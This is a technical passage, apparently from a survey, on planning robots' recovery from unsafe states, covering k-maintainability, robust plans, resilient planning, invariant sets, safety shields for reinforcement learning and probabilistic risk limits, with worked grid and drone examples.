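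At the charger with the belt running, no action is guaranteed to restore safety in the next step. Stopping the belt might fail, and driving to the corridor or charging leaves the belt on. There are four such states, one for each combination of two battery levels and two load values. Because of these four, Tumato produces no policy for any of the 32 states.

The robot could still recover from the charger. It could send the stop command again, which would probably work, or drive to the corridor and then to workstation 2, which according to the model is certain to restore safety in two steps. So when Tumato reports that it can't restore safety from a state, this means only that no single action is certain to do so.

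A robot with a low battery at workstation 2 has to stop its belt before it can leave for the charger. Tumato accepts this plan because it assumes that the stop command will eventually succeed. Oddly, it doesn't use the same assumption for safety, although that would make retrying at the charger a valid recovery. The distinction is defensible because nobody is at risk while the robot retries at the workstation, whereas every failed attempt at the charger prolongs the violation. But it leaves the robot with no instructions in a situation where retrying is obviously better than doing nothing.

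The developer could fix the machine, for example by adding a switch that cuts power to the belt. That would be the best solution if the switch really is reliable. An easier option is to delete the alternative effect from the model again. Under the resulting policy, the robot would try to stop the belt at the charger. If the belt kept running, the robot would be in the same state, so it would look up the same entry and try again. This is the right behavior, but the guarantee that the next state is safe would now be false, and the people relying on it wouldn't know.

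The maximum plan length also matters in this variant. Suppose the robot is in the corridor with a low battery and the belt running. It now has to drive to workstation 2, stop the belt, return to the corridor, drive to the charger and charge, which takes all five allowed steps. With a limit of four, Tumato would also have no solution for three of the four corridor states, even though each has a guaranteed one-step recovery. A developer who gets an unexpected report should therefore try a higher limit before redesigning the robot.

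### States that the policy doesn't cover

A developer can also deal with the four charger states by excluding them. A Tumato specification can include assumptions about which states are possible, and Tumato doesn't plan for the others. Vermaelen and Holvoet say that such assumptions are necessary to get any policy for the five-by-five grid, because many cells have no safe move. They warn against considering the resulting policy complete without these assumptions.

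Some assumptions of this kind are harmless because they exclude only states that are physically impossible. Excluding the charger states would be harmful because they can occur. The robot never drives to the charger with its belt running, but somebody could lean on the switch while it is charging, and the robot would then have no policy entry to follow. A complete policy is valuable because it covers situations that nobody expected, and each assumption reduces that coverage. Excluding a state only because the planner found no solution for it hides the lack of a solution.

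The states are also coarse. The monitoring module has to classify a robot that is halfway out of a workstation as either at the workstation or in the corridor. Vermaelen and Holvoet list the use of discrete variables among the main limitations of their approach. A developer can divide the factory into smaller locations, but this increases the number of states.

What happens between two states can also matter. In their work on Tumato's logic, Vermaelen and Holvoet describe a second robot, which carries objects from a pickup point through a corridor to a drop-off point. The robot must not be in the corridor with an unsecured object. Driving has an alternative effect in which the robot gets only as far as the corridor, so Tumato doesn't allow it to set off with an unsecured object.

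However, it gets this right only because of the alternative effect. The nominal effect of driving takes the robot straight from one end of the corridor to the other, and an unsecured object at the drop-off point breaks no rule. If the modeller had assumed that driving always succeeds, the model would contain no state in which the robot is in the corridor. The action would then pass the test, and the robot could carry loose objects through the corridor on every trip. To avoid this, the modeller has to split the drive into two actions, as in the factory model, where entering the corridor is always a separate step.

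### Two broken rules at once

All state rules have equal weight in Tumato. Vermaelen and Holvoet point out that in practice some violations are more serious than others, and suggest weighting the rules so that the solver can find the best overall solution. Weighting can matter even when the rules are unrelated, as well as when they conflict.

The factory robot has a beacon for signalling to people. Suppose a second rule requires the beacon to be on at all times, and a new action switches it on without fail. Each rule is easy to restore by itself. If the belt is running in the corridor, the robot stops it, and if the beacon is off, the robot switches it on.

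Now suppose somebody bumps into the robot in the corridor, which starts the belt and switches off the beacon. Stopping the belt leaves the beacon off, so the next state still violates a rule and the action fails the test. Switching on the beacon fails because the belt is still running. Driving to workstation 2 resolves the belt violation but leaves the beacon off. Doing two of these at once doesn't help, because Tumato checks each effect as if it came first, and one effect alone leaves a rule broken.

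The model now has 64 states. This problem occurs in the eight where the robot is in the corridor or at the charger with the belt on and the beacon off, whatever the battery level and load. Tumato would report that it can't restore safety from these states and would produce no policy, although a person could easily see what to do. There are more such combinations when a specification contains more independent rules.

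The developer can get around this by defining a single action that stops the belt and switches on the beacon together. Many machines have such a command, which puts everything into a safe configuration at once. This model is correct only if both effects occur together. If one can fail or lag, the model should include that as an alternative effect, and the action will fail the test again.

With weights, the planner could rank a robot with its belt off and its beacon dark as safer than one with its belt running and its beacon dark. It could then stop the belt first, because the belt might hurt somebody, and switch on the beacon afterwards. This two-step recovery would pass through a state that is still unsafe. According to Vermaelen, the factory case study raised the question of recoveries that need several successive actions. He proposes using the same durations or costs to choose among such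 recoveries, but does not specify exactly what the planner should guarantee along the way.

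## Planning recoveries that take several steps

Tumato accepts a recovery only if a single action is certain to restore safety. A planner can find longer recoveries by working backwards from the safe states.

### Working backwards from the safe states

Let R₀ be the set of states in which the safety condition is true. R₁ consists of R₀ and every state that has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in R₀. R₂ adds every state with an action whose outcomes all lie in R₁, and so on:

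Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ { s : some action a available in s has γ(s, a) ⊆ Rᵢ }

*A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies* (Baral and Eiter, 2004) uses this rule in a proof about systems without outside events. A state is in Rᵢ exactly when some policy is certain to restore safety from it within i steps.

The six states in this table are an invented example. S is the only safe state, and each of the others has at most one action.

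| State | Possible outcomes of its action | Return to safety |
|---|---|---|
| S | (already safe) | not needed |
| A | S | guaranteed within 1 step |
| B | A or S | guaranteed within 2 steps |
| C | B | guaranteed within 3 steps |
| D | C or E | possible |
| E | (no action available) | impossible |

The first round adds A. It doesn't add B, because B's action may lead either directly to S or to A, which is still unsafe. The second round adds B, and the third adds C. The fourth adds nothing, because D's action may lead to E, so the computation stops. Every earlier round adds at least one state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states.

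One algorithm by Baral and colleagues avoids re-examining the whole model in each round by keeping a counter for each action. The counter starts at the action's number of possible outcomes, and the planner subtracts one whenever an outcome turns out to be recoverable. When the counter reaches zero, the action becomes the policy's entry for the state where it is taken. The counter for B's action drops from 2 to 1 because of S, then to 0 because of A. The counter for D's action drops to 1 because of C and stays there. The planner handles each transition once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the model.

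Choosing entries this way also prevents loops, because every outcome of a stored action lies in an earlier set than the state where the action is taken. A policy that used just any action that stays among the recoverable states could loop. For instance, if A had a second action that led to B, a policy that used it could go back and forth between A and B forever.

Tumato's guarantee for unsafe states covers only R₁. In the variant where the factory robot's belt sometimes fails to stop, the four charger states that left Tumato without a policy are in R₂. The computation sets no requirements for the states in R₀, so it does not show whether the system can stay safe after recovering.

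### Outside events during a recovery

Outside events can interrupt a three-step recovery at any step. Suppose an event can return the system to C whenever it is in S, A or B. If the planner treats this event as another possible outcome of every action, then A's action leads to S or C, so the planner never adds A, or any other state, to R₁. It would conclude that no recovery exists, although the policy would work if the event stayed away long enough for the recovery to finish.

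Baral and colleagues avoid this conclusion by requiring only that the system recover within k undisturbed steps, which they call k-maintainability. The requirement applies to every state the system can reach from its starting states through the policy's actions and outside events, in any order. They call this set of states the closure.

An interruption restarts the count, but it can only move the system to another state in the closure, and the policy has a recovery from that state too. In the example, if the system starts in S and events can move it back to C, the closure is S, A, B and C, and the policy satisfies the definition with k = 3. If an event can also move the system from A to D, the closure includes D and E, and no policy satisfies the definition for any k.

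*Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000) introduced the idea as a weaker alternative to stability, which requires the system to keep returning to the desired states whatever the environment does. Baral and Eiter note that Dijkstra had described the idea in 1974 for distributed computer systems, calling it "self-stabilization".

Baral and colleagues illustrate the difference with two buffers that can each hold three objects. Objects arrive in the first buffer outside the agent's control. The agent can move an object to the second buffer, move one back, or process an object in the second buffer, which removes it. Its goal is to keep the first buffer empty. If objects keep arriving, the first buffer may never be empty. But even when both buffers are full, the agent can empty the first in six steps if nothing new arrives, by processing the three objects in the second buffer and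 then moving the other three across. The goal is therefore 6-maintainable.

A more modest goal needs no undisturbed period. Suppose the first buffer is allowed to hold up to two objects. When it holds three, no other object can arrive, and the agent needs at most two steps to make room. This kind of guarantee is worth checking for first because it doesn't depend on how busy the environment is.

### Computing a k-maintainable policy

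Finding such a policy is difficult because an action that starts a short recovery may lead through a state where an event can trap the system. A planner that detects this late must revise its earlier choices. According to Baral and Eiter, the algorithm that Nakamura and colleagues published in 2000 never returned a wrong policy but could fail to find a correct one that existed.

Baral and Eiter's algorithm, k-CONTROL, avoids the problem by keeping a lower bound on the number of steps that each state needs. The bound starts at 0 for desired states, 1 for the others, and "more than k" for undesired states where the agent has no action. The algorithm then raises the bounds by three rules until nothing changes:

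- An action needs at least one step more than its worst outcome.
- An undesired state needs at least as many steps as its best action.
- If an outside event can lead from a state to one marked "more than k", the first state gets that mark too.

If a starting state is marked, no suitable policy exists, and the algorithm reports this. Otherwise, in each state, the policy takes an action with the lowest bound. With k = 3 and no events, the final bounds in the example are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, while D and E are marked. If an event can lead from A to D, the third rule marks A, and the mark then spreads to B and C.

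If the model lists every state, the running time is at most proportional to k times the model's size. If variables describe the states instead, as in the factory model, the problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Baral and Eiter prove that exponential time in the worst case is unavoidable even for k = 1, with a single outside event and no uncertain actions.

Baral and colleagues also give an algorithm for users who don't care about k as long as it is finite. They say it takes linear time, but omit the proof. It first marks all states that the backward computation reaches. It then removes states from which an event can lead out of the marked set, and states where every action may lead out of it, until no such states remain.

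The algorithm as printed can go wrong. Suppose the example had two more states: P, where the agent can choose to go to A or Q, and Q, which leads only to P. Suppose also that an event can push the system from A to E. The algorithm marks A, P and Q, then removes A. P and Q stay because each can go to the other, although neither can now reach safety. If the system starts in P, the algorithm reports no failure, but the policy it returns has no entry for P. Repeating the backward computation after each round of removals would fix this. Running k-CONTROL with k set to the number of states also works, in time quadratic in the size of the input.

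A planner can keep the policy small by leaving out states outside the closure. Baral and colleagues show that k-CONTROL's approach can also yield a policy that covers as many states as possible, including some that the system should never enter. The larger policy is safer, because the closure accounts only for events that the modeller thought of. If a policy already exists, a planner can check it instead of computing one. *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, by Saribatur, Baral and Eiter, uses maintenance to verify whether a given policy can keep up its main goal when the environment allows it a respite.

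In the experiments of Baral and colleagues, the agent had to empty both buffers. With room for ten objects in each, it could not guarantee this in 20 undisturbed steps, but it could in 21. This fits a policy that processes each object as soon as it reaches the second buffer. The worst case is ten objects in the first buffer and one in the second, and the agent needs two steps for each object in the first and one step for the object in the second. With room for 30 objects in each buffer, the model had 961 states, and the smallest tested k that worked was 65. A general-purpose logic solver solved this case in 18 seconds. A direct implementation of k-CONTROL took 22 minutes, which Baral and colleagues attribute to unoptimised data structures.

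### Recoveries without a time limit

The backward computation finds strong recoveries but misses strong cyclic ones, which depend on the fairness assumption.

Suppose D's action leads to C or back to D, instead of to C or E. D still joins none of the sets, because one of its outcomes is D itself. But under fairness, the system eventually reaches C and is safe three steps later.

To find strong cyclic recoveries, a planner can start with all states and actions. It removes every state with no path to safety, then every action that may lead to a removed state. Removing actions can cut off more paths, so the planner repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the changed example, the planner keeps D. In the original, it removes E, then D's action because it may lead to E, and then D. Fairness ensures recovery when the system can keep trying, but not when an outcome leaves it with no path to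 safety.

The number of attempts the system needs depends on the probability that each one succeeds. If that probability is one half, the fairness assumption holds, and the chance of still being stuck after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. If it is one in a hundred, the assumption also holds, but the chance of still being stuck after a hundred attempts is 37%.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) gives an example with a rover. If no actions fail, a theorem guarantees that a run has at most 1,523 episodes for power missions and 1,572 for deliveries. If actions can fail, the theorem guarantees only that a run ends with probability one. At the measured success rate of about 85%, all 1,000 trials reached the goal, with a median of 4 episodes and a maximum of 25. With the rate halved, the median rose to 16 and the maximum to 60, and 9 of the 1,000 trials used up their budget of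 80 skills before finishing. These 9 trials don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes an unlimited budget, but real missions have limited time and energy.

For safety, a planner should use a strong cyclic recovery only where no strong recovery exists. It should also record which states depend on fairness for their recovery, since an engineer would want to know how often the recovery actions in those states succeed.

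### Leaving a safe state with a way back

Chrpa and colleagues call a state safe if events alone can't turn it into a dead end. A vehicle that always stayed in safe states would never cross a shipping lane, and might be unable to collect its samples. They therefore let the agent enter unsafe states if it already has a robust plan for reaching a safe one. A robust plan is a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever events occur along the way.

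Checking every combination of events would take too long, so their method keeps two sets of facts while it goes through the plan. The set p⁺ contains facts that events may have made true, and p⁻ contains facts that events may have made false. Both are empty at the start. For each action aᵢ, the method does the following:

1. It rejects the plan if aᵢ requires a fact in p⁻.
2. It removes the facts that aᵢ makes false from p⁺, and those that aᵢ makes true from p⁻.
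3. It finds all events that might now be possible, counting the facts in p⁺ as true.
4. It adds everything these events could make true to p⁺, and everything they could make false to p⁻.

The plan is robust if it passes all these checks and no fact in the goal is in p⁻ at the end.

The second test domain, Perestroika, named after a computer game, shows what the method accepts. An agent crosses a grid of platforms to collect resources. Some platforms are solid, while others shrink from large to medium to small and then disappear, killing any agent standing on them. For example, three shrinking platforms in a row, all large, might separate the agent from solid ground.

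| After the agent's | It stands on | The third platform might be |
|---|---|---|
| first move | the first platform | large or medium |
| second move | the second platform | large, medium or small |
| third move | the third platform | large, medium, small or gone |

The method rejects this plan because the agent might die on the third platform. If there were only two shrinking platforms, the third move would take the agent to solid ground, so the plan would be robust.

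The method is sound, meaning that every plan it accepts is robust. It is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some robust plans, because it tracks facts one at a time and doesn't record which ones can be true together. As an invented example, suppose a harbour gate closes when two cells both contain ships, but there is only one ship. Once the ship might have moved from the first cell to the second, the method treats both cells as possibly occupied. It therefore treats the gate as possibly closed and rejects any plan that needs it open, even though one ship could never close it.

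In exchange, it checks all events together instead of each combination separately. Chrpa and colleagues also translate the check into an ordinary planning problem. In that problem, each of the agent's actions is followed by a single artificial action that applies the effects of all the events. Planners that don't support events can then find robust plans.

The agent first looks for a robust plan all the way to its goal. Such plans usually exist only if they are short, because uncertainty grows with every step. If the agent finds none, it makes a provisional plan that limits the number of consecutive unsafe actions to one, then two, and so on up to a threshold. From its current safe state, it carries out the longest opening part of this plan that is certain to work and to end in a safe state. If there is no such part, it looks for a robust plan to the next safe state, and if that fails too,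 it waits. Then it observes the world again and repeats the process.

In one underwater problem, the vehicle has to cross a ship's route. It needs 5 steps to get past, and the ship needs 8 steps to interfere, so the vehicle goes ahead. At another crossing, the ship could arrive in time to interfere, so the vehicle stops to observe and then passes behind the ship, which can't reverse.

Chrpa and colleagues compared this method with three others on six problems in each domain, with 100 runs per problem. The table gives the lowest and highest numbers of successful runs among the six problems.

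| Method | Underwater vehicle | Perestroika |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49 to 98 | 1 to 24 |
| Replan after every event | 47 to 93 | 0 to 15 |
| Head for a safe state when danger is near | 80 to 100 | 83 to 100 |
| Robust plans between safe states | 100 | 100 |

Replanning after every event was often no better than waiting until an action became impossible, because a new plan cannot help once a ship has destroyed the vehicle. The third method, from earlier work by the same researchers, estimates the smallest number of events that could lead the agent to a dead end. It did much better, but some risk of reaching a dead end remains.

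They also gave the problems to PRP, a planner that computes strong cyclic plans. PRP solved the first underwater problem in 987 seconds and none of the others within half an hour. The robust-plan method needed an average of 0.4 seconds of planning for that first problem. The comparison is a little unfair to PRP because PRP has to prepare for every contingency before the agent starts.

The perfect scores partly reflect the choice of problems. The method guarantees that an agent that starts in a safe state won't end up in a dead end, which explains why no vehicles were destroyed. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach its goal. The agent did so every time because safe states in these domains are close together. Chrpa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't get the agent across three shrinking platforms, although a strong cyclic plan can. Under that plan, the agent waits on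 the first platform until the other two are large enough, and steps back if its own platform becomes small. A robust plan can't include such decisions because its actions are fixed in advance.

In a case like this, the algorithm waits forever in a safe state. The lunar rover ended four runs similarly. It reached a state from which its planner had no solution and held its position, having taken no irreversible action. Stopping safely is a good way to fail, provided that somebody notices the system has stopped. Chrpa and colleagues also require domain experts to describe the safe states in advance, and an error in that description would invalidate the guarantee.

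### Actions that fail

The events in their model are uncertain, but every action has its intended effect. Other planners allow a limited total number of action failures. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) credits Domshlak (2013) with plans that are certain to reach the goal even if an operation fails up to a given number of times. In *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues define a K-resilient plan as one where the agent can still reach its goal, replanning if necessary, as long as no more than K actions fail.

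In an invented example, a vehicle has to return to its base either through a channel or around a headland. The channel leads to a bay with one route to the base, and the way around the headland leads to a bay with two. If an action fails, the vehicle stays where it is and can't use that route again. If at most one action can fail (K = 1), the vehicle should try the headland first, because if one of the two final routes fails, it can take the other. If it can't get around the headland, it should take the channel, and the single route from that bay will work because the one allowed failure has already happened. With K = 2, the vehicle has no resilient plan, because both routes from the bay past the headland could fail.

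The right action therefore depends on both where the vehicle is and what has already failed. A planner can add the earlier failures to the state and then use the backward computation. Baral and colleagues describe how Jensen, Veloso and Bryant used this kind of approach to turn planning for up to n errors into a strong planning problem. Adding failures to the state increases the number of states. If any of 18 actions can fail permanently, there are 172 combinations of up to two failures, and each could occur in every state of the original model.

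*Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Rovetta, 2025) develops the same idea for cases where external factors make planned actions infeasible. *Improving Resilient Planning Through Landmarks and Regressed State Formulas* (Rovetta, Gerevini and colleagues) makes two changes to an existing algorithm, RESPLAN. The first uses landmarks, facts or actions that every plan must include, to skip useless parts of the search. This saves the most time when no resilient plan exists, presumably because an essential action without a substitute rules out many plans at once. The second reuses existing plans by working backwards from the goal to find the conditions under which they still succeed. For safety, the faster negative answers may be the more valuable result, since a developer who learns early that no resilient plan exists can still add a spare part.

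K-resilience protects against at most K failures over the whole run, while k-maintainability allows any number of interruptions but guarantees recovery only when the agent gets k undisturbed steps. A robot that works for years will exceed any small K unless repairs reset the count. Baral and colleagues expect policies for a limited number of errors to be easier to construct, but leave open whether the two notions are formally related. If failures exceed K, the agent needs a fallback. The multi-tier paper suggests that it could switch to a less ambitious goal after observing a certain number of failures.

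Counting failures also treats a worn-out motor and a new one alike. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a Markov decision process in which the probability of a breakdown depends on the state and the action, and use can wear an actuator out. The robots plan for reduced capacity, for example by keeping critical actuators in reserve. This can make the part needed for a recovery more likely to still work, but it doesn't guarantee a recovery after a fixed number of failures.

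## Finding the states from which safety cannot be guaranteed

The backward computation of recoveries counts every safe state as a success, even one where the next step may bring another violation. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a state dangerous if the environment can eventually force a violation, whatever the system does. In their example, a delivery drone flies among buildings in a southwest wind. It hasn't hit anything yet, but the wind can push it into a building whether it now flies north or east.

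### Deleting states with no safe way to continue

A controlled invariant set is a set of safe states in which the system can keep itself forever by choosing suitable actions. To compute the largest one, a planner starts with S₀, the set of all safe states, and deletes every state in which no action is certain to stay inside. This may leave other states without such an action, so the planner repeats the step until a pass deletes nothing:

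Sᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Sᵢ : some action a available in s has γ(s, a) ⊆ Sᵢ }

The result contains every other controlled invariant set. If C is such a set, all its states are safe, so C lies within S₀. Each state in C also has an action whose outcomes all lie in C. As long as no state of C has been deleted, that action is certain to stay within the remaining states, so the next pass deletes no state of C either. The result therefore contains all of C.

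Könighofer and colleagues do the same computation starting from a list of the unsafe states. They add every state where, whichever action the system takes, the environment can respond with a move into a state already on the list. The running time grows linearly with the size of the model.

The first pass also deletes safe states in which the system has no available action. In *Constraint-Based Controller Synthesis in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observable Domains*, Pralet, Verfaillie and colleagues (2010) define safety-oriented control to require that the system never get stuck and that every state it passes through be safe.

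### Nine safe cells and no guarantee

The five-by-five grid of Vermaelen and Holvoet, whose outer ring is unsafe, shows how much the computation can delete. Suppose the robot can move in four directions but can't stand still, and any move may drift into the cell on either side of the intended one. The nine inner cells are safe.

| Pass | Cells deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The four corners of the inner square | Every move may end in the outer ring |
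| 2 | The centre | Every move may end in a corner |
| 3 | The other four | The only move that avoids the outer ring may end in the centre |

No cells are left, so the robot can't guarantee its safety from any cell, although nine cells are safe now. The pass in which a cell disappears also shows how many more safe moves the robot can guarantee from it. From a cell that disappears in the third pass, the robot can guarantee two more safe moves, but not a third.

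If the robot may stand still, no pass deletes any cells, because standing still keeps it in a safe cell. More room also helps. On a six-by-six grid with an unsafe outer ring, the inner square has 16 cells. The first pass deletes its four corners and the second deletes nothing, so the robot can keep moving among the other 12 cells forever. If the computation ends with an empty set, the developer can therefore look for a way to stop the robot or give it more space.

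The policy that Vermaelen and Holvoet published for their grid takes the robot to a destination and leaves out the cells that they excluded by assumption. Tumato can find a policy without such assumptions only if the first pass deletes no states. The first pass deletes none of the factory robot's 24 safe states, but it does delete the corners of the grid's inner square.

### Shields

A planner can take the controlled invariant set into account while it computes a policy. A reinforcement learning system, however, learns its policy by trial and error. A shield is a program that keeps the learner from taking any action that might move it out of the set. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the choice if it isn't permitted.

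A shield built from the largest set interferes as little as possible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves this for post-shields, which override the learner's action only when it would take the system out of the set. The shield's model can omit everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

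In one demonstration, a drone had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone, which was modeled as trying to collide with it. The shielded drone never collided with anything, even during training. It also learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed, because it didn't have to learn to avoid collisions.

The system may start outside the set, or somebody may push it out. From a safe state outside the set, no policy can guarantee a violation-free return, because otherwise the computation would have kept that state. From an unsafe state, a guaranteed return may exist. Suppose the robot on the five-by-five grid can stand still, and somebody pushes it into the outer ring, halfway up the left side. Moving right is certain to bring it back. From the next cell down, the robot might drift as it moves right and stay in the ring.

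Könighofer and colleagues say that developers have to define a fallback for such cases. It could be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available. Where a guaranteed recovery exists, the backward computation can supply a better fallback. The computation has to start from the controlled invariant set, not from all the safe states, so that the recovery ends where the system can stay safe.

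Sometimes safety cannot be guaranteed from any state, so there is no safe set to return to. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, report that this is common and can happen when the requirements contradict each other. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to relax the safety requirements if possible.

### States that look the same

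So far, we have assumed that the system can identify its current state. In an example by Pralet and colleagues, a robot on a grid with three columns and two rows can detect only the walls around it. It starts in the middle column, where the upper and lower cells look the same, and it must never enter the lower right cell. Moving right would be safe from the upper cell but not from the lower one. Because the robot can't tell them apart, it has to move left, which is safe from both.

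A system that can't tell which state it is in may therefore be unable to guarantee safety, even from a state where safety is possible. The planner has to consider sets of states that fit the observations, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) makes this more manageable by dividing the model and its safety conditions into smaller parts. It computes a local shield for each part and combines these into one that still guarantees safety.

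### Detecting dead ends without listing every state

Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states, so a planner often can't examine them one by one. Research on dead ends, which are states from which a goal can't be reached, offers some alternatives. If the goal is to restore the safety condition, the same methods find violations that can never end.

Probably no method can quickly find every state from which safety cannot be guaranteed. *The FF Planning System* (2011) shows that even deciding whether a planning problem has any dead ends is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds exactly the states from which no policy solves the problem, but it must go through all the states.

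Many planners instead test each state they reach with a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. If the goal is unreachable even in that problem, the state is a dead end. This test is quick but misses some dead ends. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes two planes that block each other at an airport. In the simplified problem, space that was once free stays free, so the planes can pass through each other. The planner may keep moving other planes for a long time before it detects that these two are stuck.

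In *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016) look for traps before the search begins. A trap is a condition that stays true forever once it is true, whatever the system does. If it also rules out the goal, every state that satisfies it is a dead end. Traps are closely related to controlled invariant sets, in which the system can always choose to stay, except that the system has no way to leave a trap.

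One example comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player can push blocks but not pull them. A block is in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is to push it to the middle of the top row. Pushing it in any direction but up puts it against a wall that it can never leave, so the goal can no longer be reached.

To find this trap, the algorithm lists the facts that can't be true when the goal is met: the block is outside the goal cell, the player is in the goal cell, or the goal cell is empty. It then crosses out every fact from which some action can lead to a state where none of the remaining facts is certain to hold. It first crosses out "the block is in the centre" and "the goal cell is empty", because the player may be able to push the block into the goal cell. It next crosses out "the player is in the goal cell", because the player can step away. The trap is what remains, that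 the block is in one of the other seven cells.

The algorithm can also consider combinations of up to k facts at a time. With a larger k, it detects more dead ends, but its running time grows exponentially in k. In tests on eight planning domains, a simple breadth-first search solved 51 problems without traps and 70 with them, whether k was 1 or 2. In a domain about trucks, the traps reduced the number of generated states by a factor of about 100 for k = 1 and 730 for k = 2. In another test, computing the traps took an average of 0.1 seconds for k = 1 and almost five minutes for k = 2. In one domain, the algorithm found no traps.

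A planner can also learn traps from the dead ends it encounters. In *Search and Learn*, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2017) describe a planner that waits until its search has shown that a group of states cannot reach the goal, then reduces the description of each state to the facts that matter. If a truck runs out of fuel between two towns with three parcels on board, the parcels make no difference, so the planner can learn to avoid every state in which the truck has an empty tank in that place. These traps may have exits, as long as each one leads to a state that another test already recognises as a dead end. They report that the method helps most in domains with limited resources, where it outperformed the best existing methods.

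Uncertain outcomes require one more step, because an action can be bad even if only one of its outcomes is a dead end. *PRP Rebooted* (2023), an improved version of the planner PRP, reduces the description of each dead end it finds in a similar way. It then works backwards through all the actions and outcomes that could lead there and discards every part of its unfinished policy that the dead end affects.

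These tests can all rule out states, but safety may still be impossible to guarantee from a state that passes them. A developer who needs a guarantee has to check the finished policy.

### Limiting the probability of a violation

The deletion of states treats an outcome with a probability of one in a million like any other possible outcome. If this leaves no states, a planner that knows the probabilities can limit the risk instead. Let pₕ(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For safe states, p₀(s) = 0, and a planner computes the rest one step at a time:

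pₕ(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · pₕ₋₁(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

Suppose each move on the five-by-five grid, with no option to stand still, has a 5% chance of drifting to either side. The lowest possible risk within 20 moves is then about 4.1% from the four side cells of the inner square, 4.4% from its centre and 8.7% from its corners. With a limit of 5%, the side cells and the centre are acceptable but the corners are not, whereas the earlier computation deleted all nine cells.

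The risk depends heavily on the number of steps considered. Over 1,000 moves, the risk from a side cell is about 90%, even if the robot always makes the best move. Könighofer and colleagues recommend calculating risk over a limited number of steps, such as the length of the mission or the expected battery life, because an unlikely event will almost certainly happen if the system runs for long enough. A 5% limit on risk over the next 20 moves, renewed after each move, is a much weaker guarantee than a 5% limit over the robot's whole working life.

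If every route to the goal might lead to a dead end, a planner has to make the same compromise. It cannot guarantee success, but it can find the least risky route by using the formula with dead ends in place of unsafe states. Steinmetz and Hoffmann mention SixthSense, a technique that learns to recognise dead ends in probabilistic planning.

### Why a shield can't keep exactly to a risk limit

A shield that allows a little risk at each step may allow too much in total. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a risky action is acceptable once, but not repeatedly. Their shield permits it every time, because the system could always behave perfectly from then on. They acknowledge that a system taking the action at every step will exceed the limit.

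Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can solve this problem completely. Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends a vehicle down one of two roads. On each road, the vehicle can drive carefully and be certain to stay safe, or drive recklessly and be certain to crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy can be reckless on either road and stay within this limit, but not on both, because it would then always crash.

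Suppose the vehicle is on the first road and is about to drive recklessly. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with an acceptable policy that would have been careful on the second road. If the shield allows it, the shield has to block recklessness on the second road, which interferes with an acceptable policy that is reckless only there. The right decision depends on what the vehicle would have done on the other road, but the shield observes only the road the vehicle is on.

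Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always keep risk within the limit but block some acceptable policies. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the system's earlier choices. For each choice, they compute the highest risk that any permitted behaviour could cause if the shield also allowed that choice, and they allow it only if that risk is within the limit. In the example with two roads, the shield would permit recklessness on whichever road appears first in the log.

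The shield can also learn while the system is running, but it may add new choices only between runs. If it added them immediately, the shield would allow a vehicle on the first road to be reckless there, and in another run it would allow the same on the second road. The vehicle would crash every time, even though each decision would look acceptable by itself.

### What caution costs

Heck and colleagues also measured how much freedom different shields leave a system. The table shows their results for a system that pursued its task without regard for safety, with a risk limit of 20%. Each entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, then the share of the system's choices that the shield allowed.

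| Problem | Risk without a shield | No risk allowed | Limit on added risk at each step | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Drone, smaller area | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Drone, larger area | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 20.0%; 74% |

In the corridor, the system was already within the limit, yet the strictest shield blocked 98% of its choices. The shield that limits added risk at each step exceeded the limit in two of the four problems. In the larger drone area, it allowed more choices than the shield built from a log and kept the risk lower, but nothing guaranteed that result.

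A stricter shield can also worsen performance. In another demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, wind could blow a drone off course, and the shields allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over 20 steps. With the 0% shield, the drone took a long detour around a building. With the 3% and 5% shields, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with the 0% shield or no shield.

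Results vary by task. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery floor next to lava, using shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1%. Both shields made the agents keep their distance from the lava, and the agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations. An agent without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

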